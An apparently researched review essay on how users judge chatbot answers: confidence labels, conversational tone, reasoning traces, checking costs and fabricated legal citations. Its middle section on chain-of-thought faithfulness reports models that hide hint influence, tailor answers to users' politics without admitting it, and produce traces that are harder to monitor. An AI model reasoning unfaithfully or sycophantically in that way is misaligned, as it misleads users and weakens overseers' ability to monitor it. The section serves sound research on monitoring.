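The experiment made two comparisons. The main one was between types of indicator, such as labels and percentages. It combined people who saw high confidence with those who saw low confidence, so it could not show whether people responded to the level of confidence. The type of indicator explained about 0.2% of the variation in perceived accuracy, and no two types differed clearly on that measure. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages did, but not clearly more than having no indicator. After people learned the truth, the type made no detectable difference to their trust.

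A second analysis included only people who had seen some indication of confidence. They rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. The high-confidence label raised ratings by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong.

In this experiment the label contained no information about whether an answer was right, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to carry a high rating. If every right answer had been labeled "high" and every wrong one "low", we roughly estimate that the two small differences would have added up to about 0.3 points, raising the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.59. That is still well below what people achieved with matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation.

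Differences in design may explain much of this. In the earlier experiments, each person judged 40 answers and could compare an "I am sure" with an "I am not sure". Warren and colleagues showed each person a single answer, so those who saw "low confidence" had nothing to compare it with. Differences between generous and strict raters also added noise to the results. Participants saw a static screenshot and didn't have to make a decision, and the answers shown to all 5,151 of them came from only three pairs of right and wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence label makes little difference to a first impression, but weak evidence about how it affects someone who uses the same chatbot every day.

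Confidence labels can also backfire. Overall, trust fell slightly more among people who saw a high-confidence label than among those who saw a low-confidence one (0.57 points versus 0.41). Warren and colleagues think a confident error breaks an expectation the label created, and they suggest that developers err on the side of caution. Part of the difference may arise only because people who saw the high-confidence label started with more trust to lose.

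### Conversational and warm answers

A friendly tone makes people trust answers more, even when the answers are absurd. Liao and Sundar tested this in a preregistered experiment in *Chat but Verify*. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in a Penn State University article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

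People found the incorrect information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Many people assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, and the conversation seems to have weakened this assumption. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. The finding supports Heersmink and colleagues' suggestion, which they did not test, that an easy conversation encourages too much trust.

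Liao and Sundar also tested three ways of prompting people to check: a small warning icon, a button they could click to verify the answer, and a button they had to click before continuing. A fourth group saw none of these. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not explain all of their lower trust.

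Every answer in this experiment was wrong, so lower trust was always an improvement. The results cannot show whether the buttons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because that would require people to still trust right answers. They also cannot show that a conversational style does harm overall, since it might persuade people to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

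Yazan (2026) found a similar effect of style when people could use both a chatbot and a web search. A warm conversational style made users more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked answers in almost any context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. People who check everything will catch more errors, but not because they notice which answers look doubtful.

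### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Seeing a fluent answer can also change how people judge their own knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants received difficult questions and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong.

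When AI was available, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they had asked for its advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled.

Before they saw the advice, many of these people presumably knew that they did not know the answer, but they seem to have lost that awareness when they read a fluent reply. The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose for guessing by models also partly worked on people. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

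The experiments isolate the effect of having an answer available, but the harm they show is greater than in ordinary use. If a chatbot is right on most questions, someone who takes its advice instead of saying "I don't know" will usually be better off. The advice does harm when the chatbot is wrong and the person would otherwise not have answered.

### Marking the doubtful sentences

A user can't tell from a single confidence figure which parts of a long answer may be unreliable. Some interfaces highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of highlighting in a system that answers questions from a collection of documents.

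Twelve participants each completed 80 exercises about fictional companies. In each, they read an AI answer, could open the documents behind it, and then took a three-question quiz. The researchers had inserted errors into many of the answers, including claims that contradicted the documents and claims the documents didn't support. GPT-5 compared each sentence of the answers with the documents and flagged the suspicious ones.

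| Display | Quiz answers right |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours, with explanations | 86.9% |

The best display cut the share of wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 12.5%. Most of the gain came from showing people where to look, and the later additions made no clear difference. Yet participants ranked the richer displays as more useful, with the one that included explanations highest. Developers who choose a display by asking users what they like may add features that do not help.

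The highlights in this study were unusually accurate, probably because GPT-5 had documents to check against. It flagged all 104 of the faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. When Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in a smaller follow-up test, quiz scores were lower. People seem to follow the highlights at least somewhat, even when they are wrong.

Less accurate highlighting may mostly make people more cautious. According to Warren and colleagues, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

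### Which signals improve discrimination

A signal can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two. In these experiments, longer explanations and a conversational tone raised people's trust without indicating which answers were right. If a developer made a chatbot terser and less friendly, its users would probably trust it less, but they would be no better at spotting its errors.

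Statements of confidence can help people judge whether an answer is right, but they don't always. When Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence labels regardless of whether the answers were right, the labels only raised or lowered people's ratings. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they remained worse at it than the model. Highlighting is the only signal here that also led to more correct answers, but participants in that study had accurate highlights and access to the source documents.

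More accurate models will reduce overconfidence even if people get no better at judging their answers. But as errors become rarer, people will get less practice at noticing them.

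## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer?

A reasoning trace gives a reader more to check than a confidence label does, because it may contain a step she can recognise as wrong. But whether a trace helps her judge the answer is a separate question from whether it faithfully shows how the model produced it. A model might guess the solution to a maths problem and then write a valid proof, which would misrepresent where the answer came from but still give anyone who could follow it an excellent reason to accept the answer. Another model might recall the wrong date for a battle and accurately report in its trace that it relied on that date, but this wouldn't help a reader who didn't know the correct one.

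Faithfulness matters most to readers who can't check the steps, because they have to treat the trace as evidence of what the model did. If the trace describes a comparison of three sources that the model never made, they will trust the answer for a false reason.

### How researchers test faithfulness

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace, or chain of thought, can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

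- The model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards. Researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace admits using it.
- The model has to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers remove or alter steps and see whether its performance drops.
- The text carries hidden information in the choice or order of words. Researchers paraphrase the trace and see whether the model then does worse.

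Most of the published figures come from the hint test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. They keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer, since otherwise there may be no influence to admit. The score is

admission rate = traces that admit using the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

If hints change 100 answers out of 500, and 25 of those 100 traces admit it, the rate is 25%.

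Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. They planted biases, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that these biases systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness, although it makes explanations more convincing to readers.

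Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The rates also depended on the method of classification, differing by up to 13 percentage points when Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases.

Ordinary users give hints too, for example by asking "Wasn't it 1815?" In Young's tests, models disclosed the influence of sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody, only 54% of the time. Someone who asks a leading question may therefore get her own guess back, with reasons that look independent of it.

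A reader who sees only the final answer is less likely to find out that a hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. By these figures, someone who read the traces would have found an acknowledgement about 88% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answers.

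### Influence from outside the question

A reasoning trace can include a hint without showing that it affected the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only traces with an explicit statement of intent to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as whether she was liberal or conservative. The information came either in her message or through a lookup tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer her views.

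All 15 models less often admitted tailoring their answers when the information came through a tool, and when they had to infer the preference. The difference associated with using a tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, although the wording was the same with or without the tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference.

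This could mislead somebody whose chatbot reads her email or remembers earlier conversations. The chatbot may give her a political answer that suits her, along with a trace that looks like impartial reasoning, and she may take its agreement as evidence that she is right. But Gema and colleagues probably counted some answers that matched the user's preference for other reasons, and leaving the preference out of the trace would not be misleading in those cases. They limited this problem by using only cases where the model's answers didn't firmly favor either side without information about the user's preference.

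Chance can also affect hint tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and argues against drawing conclusions from a single run. If the model would sometimes have chosen the hinted option without the hint, a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate.

Most of these tests used open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can read. For the leading closed models, the public depends largely on what developers report. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are substantially harder to monitor for bad behaviour than those of earlier models.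 It also reported that the model can do many more tasks without writing a trace, which leaves readers less to inspect even if everything the model does write is faithful.

### A case for self-explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests detect only explanations' failures. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, an observer should be better able to predict the model's diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

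They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics. Other language models acted as the observers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even those from stronger models. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own workings that outsiders lack.

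Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every observer who read them made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking active measures, but it did swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

These results are compatible with the low disclosure rates in hint tests, because an explanation can be informative on average and still leave out something that influenced the answer. They don't show that explanations help people judge answers, because the observers were models and they predicted what another model would say, not whether it was right. For example, an explanation might reveal that a model diagnoses heart disease in every man over 60. A reader could then easily predict the model's diagnoses, but would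 need some medical knowledge to see that the rule is bad.

### How people read traces

People are poor at working out how the steps of a reasoning trace depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was still right only 42% of the time.

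Many users take an explanation as an account of how the system reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers, especially when it cited sources or set out its answer in steps. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

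A reader can misunderstand how the steps in a reasoning trace connect and still notice an arithmetic mistake in one of them. To find out whether traces help people judge answers, researchers have to show people the traces and see which answers they accept.

### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four drawn at random.

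The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by another model. The fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was right, written afterwards by a different model. The fifth saw an explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
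|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives slightly different figures for correct judgements, such as 53.8% with the answer alone and 60.4% with the trace. Its separate figures for precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) allow a check on the table. Because half of the answers were wrong,

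wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, which gives

76.0% × 0.421 ÷ 0.579 = 55%

The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the two-sided one, all within about 1.5 percentage points of the figures in the table.

### Do traces persuade without informing?

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not they are right. If the trace had only been persuasive, people should have accepted more wrong answers too.

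They also say that traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but their figures show a share of 47.3% with the answer alone and 41.9% with the trace. All four groups that saw some explanation had a lower share than the group that saw only the answer. They attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same background.

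People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw the trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. They were more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the two groups made almost the same share of correct judgements. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that only the two-sided explanation helped people make that distinction.

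Which of the two is more useful depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would accept about 68 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones with the trace, and about 61 right and 4.7 wrong with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers from a system this reliable.

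The two-sided explanation also has a practical weakness, because a model can invent reasons to doubt any answer. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the case against it is mostly a list of mistakes somebody might make in the calculation. Such objections help people judge an answer only if they are stronger when the answer is wrong.

These comparisons are all uncertain because each group made about 200 judgements, half of them about wrong answers. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers is roughly 2 to 28 percentage points. For wrong answers it is about −14 to +14 points, so the trace could have had a considerable benefit or harm that went undetected. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and some people are more trusting than others.

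Palod and colleagues compared every condition with the two-sided explanation, using statistical tests that allow for differences between people and between problems, so no test compares the trace with the answer alone. With the two-sided explanation, people made significantly more correct judgements than with the answer alone (p = 0.032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). But the paper reports 15 such tests, and a simpler comparison puts the gain in correct judgements over the answer alone between −3 and +17 points. The difference in correct judgements between the trace and the two-sided explanation was negligible (p = 0.93).

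The study therefore gives some reason to think that an explanation can help people recognise right answers. It is too small to show whether a trace helps them reject wrong ones. The summary condition is closest to what most chatbot users see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead of full traces. The summary did somewhat worse than the full trace, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

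### Whether people feel helped

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful, but only 57% of the traces. Yet the one-sided explanations couldn't show how the AI reached its answer, because a different model had written them afterwards.

When readers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood seems to have made people less critical. But an unhelpful trace may also have been a sign that the answer was more likely to be wrong. The paper's figures imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a summary that tidies up a confused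 trace would remove a useful clue.

### Sources and contradictions

In the larger experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw all four versions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

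| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The one-sided explanation in the smaller study was a similar text and had similar effects (14 and 4 points). In both experiments, a model wrote the explanation to defend an answer it was given, so neither result shows how a genuine reasoning trace would affect agreement.

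Explanations also made people less curious. People wanted to ask a follow-up question about 28% of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation, compared with 65% when they didn't.

Sources helped people judge answers by raising agreement with right ones and lowering it with wrong ones. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a chatbot's sources sometimes aren't. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

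Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations placed more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not plant them, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The result is still plausible because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. But if developers train models to write more consistent explanations without making the answers more accurate, readers will lose this clue.

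### What interpretability could offer a user

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation directly instead of relying on what it writes. Their work might eventually make models easier for specialists to understand. But an ordinary user could do little with a map of the components that produced her answer, because there would be too many to examine. A short warning based on such a map would be more useful to her.

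One possible warning is that the answer is probably wrong. Young cites research that looks inside models for information about correctness that is missing from their reasoning traces. In related work, Nguyen and colleagues used a small network to recognise unanswerable questions. A chatbot could display such a signal next to the answer, but the user would need to know how often it is right and whether developers had tested it on questions like hers. She would then be relying on the detector's track record, as computational reliabilists recommend, instead of the model's account of its reasoning.

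It would also help to warn users when something other than the evidence, such as their politics, has affected an answer. A provider may not need interpretability for this, because it could ask the model the same question several times with and without the information about the user, and tell the user if the answer tends to change. This would show that the information affected the answer, but not how.

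Outsiders would need access to the model to test either kind of warning. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties the full traces and relevant details of a model's design. Developers have reason to be reluctant because competitors could train their own models on the traces, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Limiting access to qualified testers reduces both risks, but ordinary users would then depend on the testers.

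### A better experiment

Researchers could test whether traces inform people by showing several groups the same answers. One group would also see the model's actual trace, and another would see an equally long and fluent defence that a different model wrote without seeing the trace. A third group would see only the answer. A fourth could see the trace without its hesitations and abandoned attempts, which would show whether these help readers notice errors. Researchers could also vary the soundness of the reasoning independently of how confident it sounds, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) set out to do.

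Future studies would need many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in how often people accept wrong answers, they would need about 200 people in each group if everyone judged four wrong answers, and more if some people are generally more trusting than others. They should include experts as well as novices, and use a current model at its normal accuracy, since people may read less carefully when errors are rare.

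If the actual traces helped people reject wrong answers and the substitute defences did not, users would have a good reason to demand full traces. If both helped equally, the benefit would come from having an argument to examine, which a provider could supply without disclosing how the model reached its answer.

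## Can checking take the place of trust?

A user can check a chatbot's answer against an outside source, such as a court record or a textbook, instead of judging it by its wording or reasoning. If she did this with every answer, she wouldn't need to trust the chatbot. But that would use up much of the time the chatbot saves her, so she needs some way to decide which answers to check.

### Trust with vigilance

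*Caveat Usor*, a philosophy abstract whose title means "let the user beware", proposes that users trust an AI system but stay ready to stop. It treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which the user has stopped asking whether the system is doing its job. People can have this attitude to a machine even if no machine could betray them. But any judgement that a system is trustworthy may be wrong, so the abstract concludes that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however good its design. It says trust should come with epistemic vigilance, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when the system shows signs of malfunction or unreliability.

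This kind of vigilance accompanies trust rather than replacing it. It doesn't involve actively searching for errors, because someone who does that is already questioning the system. A driver who trusts her brakes doesn't inspect them before every trip, but she pulls over if they start to grind.

Vigilance takes very little effort while nothing seems wrong, and it is how people treat most of the things and people they depend on. But it only catches errors that show some sign of being wrong. A vigilant user who knew roughly when Leonardo lived would question the claim that he painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, but she would have no reason to question the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper, which looked like any other research finding. To catch errors like that, she has to decide to check before she sees anything wrong, as Illingworth now does with numbers.

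### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays, on average, when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. This assumes that a user who finds an error avoids the whole loss, and that the check never leads her to reject a right answer.

Suppose a check takes $15 worth of a user's time and finds 98% of errors. The table shows the average loss it prevents.

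| Loss from an error | 1% of answers wrong | 20% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $98 | $1,960 |
| $200 | $2 | $39 |

If an error would cost $10,000, the check is worth $15 at either error rate, so the user can decide to check without knowing how reliable the chatbot is. If an error would cost $200, she should check when 20% of answers are wrong but not when 1% are. The break-even error rate is

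15 ÷ (0.98 × 200) = 7.7%

With these figures, a user who knows only that the error rate is somewhere between 1% and 20% can't tell whether to check when the possible loss is between about $77 and $1,530. Below that range, checking isn't worth the cost even at a 20% error rate, and above it, checking is worth the cost even at 1%. Within the range, she needs a track record for the kind of question she is asking, as the reliabilists recommend.

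She could build one herself by checking 39 similar answers. If she finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point. The checking would take $585 worth of her time, which makes sense only if she expects to ask many more such questions before an update changes the model.

A cheaper check can also settle whether the user should check an answer. If a check cost $1 instead of $15, it would be worth doing to avoid a $200 loss even at an error rate of 1%. A developer who makes answers easier to check may therefore help this user as much as one who tells her the error rate.

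### How often people check

How often people say they check AI answers seems to depend heavily on who is asked and how. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, and 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. The researchers asked about seven ways of checking, from looking something up online to discussing it with a friend, so "some of the time" covers very different habits. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers.

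The most common reasons people gave for checking were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to be sure before passing them on (52.2%). Only 38.9% said they checked because the subject was important or the stakes were high, though some of the others may have considered the stakes too. Most respondents (81%) had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past month. Even so, respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise. In interviews before the survey, one participant said she would probably skip the sources when in a rush, because "I would have to do extra work".

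Checking may be rarer for health questions, where errors can do serious harm. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online about where they looked for health information. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 12 said they had cross-checked what it told them and 30 said they had followed its advice. So at least 18 of those 30 followed the advice without cross-checking it.

The low rate of checking doesn't show that these people trusted chatbots more than other sources. They were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and a person who doesn't intend to act on an answer has less reason to check it. The sample was also small. Of the 63 people, 12 checked, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%.

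### Advisers backed by an organisation

A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has another reason not to check the answer, because she can reasonably assume that the airline stands behind it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews existing research on how people handle errors by such advisers, but includes no new experiment. Its main table covers 18 earlier studies, mostly in related settings such as quizzes, online shopping and medical questions, because studies of real organisations' chatbots are rare.

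The review distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification is checking it, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So if a warning fails to change people's decisions, most of these studies can't show why. People may have ignored the warning, believed it but not bothered to check, or checked and missed the error.

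The difference matters because losses at each step multiply. Suppose half of users suspect that a wrong answer may be wrong, half of those check it, and the check finds 98% of errors. The share of users who catch the error is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 24.5%

A perfect check would raise this only to 25%, while getting every suspicious user to check would double it. There is some evidence that people suspect an error but don't check. One reviewed study recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot after researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in its answers. One pattern that distinguished the people who relied on the chatbot too much was accepting a falsehood despite hesitating over it.

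General warnings did little in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In a randomised trial, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether they took its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. We would expect this from the rule for checking, because a warning about invented statistics, unlike one that applies equally to every answer, helps users choose which answers to check.

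Illingworth's habit of checking numbers is an example of what the review calls category-based scepticism, which comes from knowing that some kinds of content are more error-prone or more important. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content, so nobody has shown that people in general are more careful with figures or citations than with other claims.

Organisations can also check answers for their users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that the review discusses, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the customer could in principle have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. An airline can test its chatbot's answers about refunds once for all its passengers, which takes far less effort than having each passenger search the website, so it seems sensible to make the airline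 pay for the errors.

### Sources that do not exist

Citations make checking easier because the user doesn't have to find the evidence herself. Blanchard and colleagues count them among the more reliable aids, but most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source. A citation also has to lead to a real document that supports the claim.

Many researchers have published references to works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint server moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

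Familiarity with language models doesn't seem to prevent this. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing, whose authors presumably know that models invent references. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

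Automatic audits can also exaggerate the number of invented citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier estimate that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. The software had garbled references when reading PDF files, which made them look invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, flagged 464 suspicious references but confirmed by hand that only 30 were invented. The researchers were deliberately cautious, so a few of the others may have been invented too. Still, a user whose tool raised 15 alarms for every confirmed fake would soon lose patience with it, and the simple rule for checking does not account for the effort wasted on false alarms.

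According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that the newest ones hardly ever invent references, though they have become more inclined to agree with the user. The remaining problem is sources that exist but don't support the claim.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Legal research tools show why a genuine link isn't enough. They retrieve documents from a legal database and give them to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. Providers advertised this method as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to the three tools described earlier and to GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. The legal tools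 did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Westlaw's tool managed 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

These figures don't strictly contradict the promise about links, because Magesh and colleagues also counted answers as hallucinations if they contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported them. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI applied the standard for abortion laws from *Casey*, a real case that a lawyer could have looked up but that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

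The tools in the study are more than two years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current tools. But similar mistakes still occur. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions new research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. Her guide for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, provides a check for each kind of mistake.

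| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation in a database |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A court has overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The first check takes almost no effort or money. The Free Law Project's lookup service compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. The other checks take more time, money or expertise.

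Suppose a model gives a lawyer 100 case citations, of which ten are invented and another ten are real but misdescribed. Checking that each case exists removes the ten invented ones, but ten of the remaining 90, or 11%, are still wrong. If a better model invents no cases but still misdescribes ten, the same check finds no errors, and a lawyer who relies on it will file ten false claims. The quickest check therefore becomes less useful as models invent fewer cases, while reading the cases to catch misdescriptions takes as long as before.

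### Fabricated citations in court

Many lawyers don't check AI answers, even though courts can fine them and their clients can lose. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases around the world involving AI-hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. His coverage is best for the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

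The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by the time Robert wrote, with more than five weeks left. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

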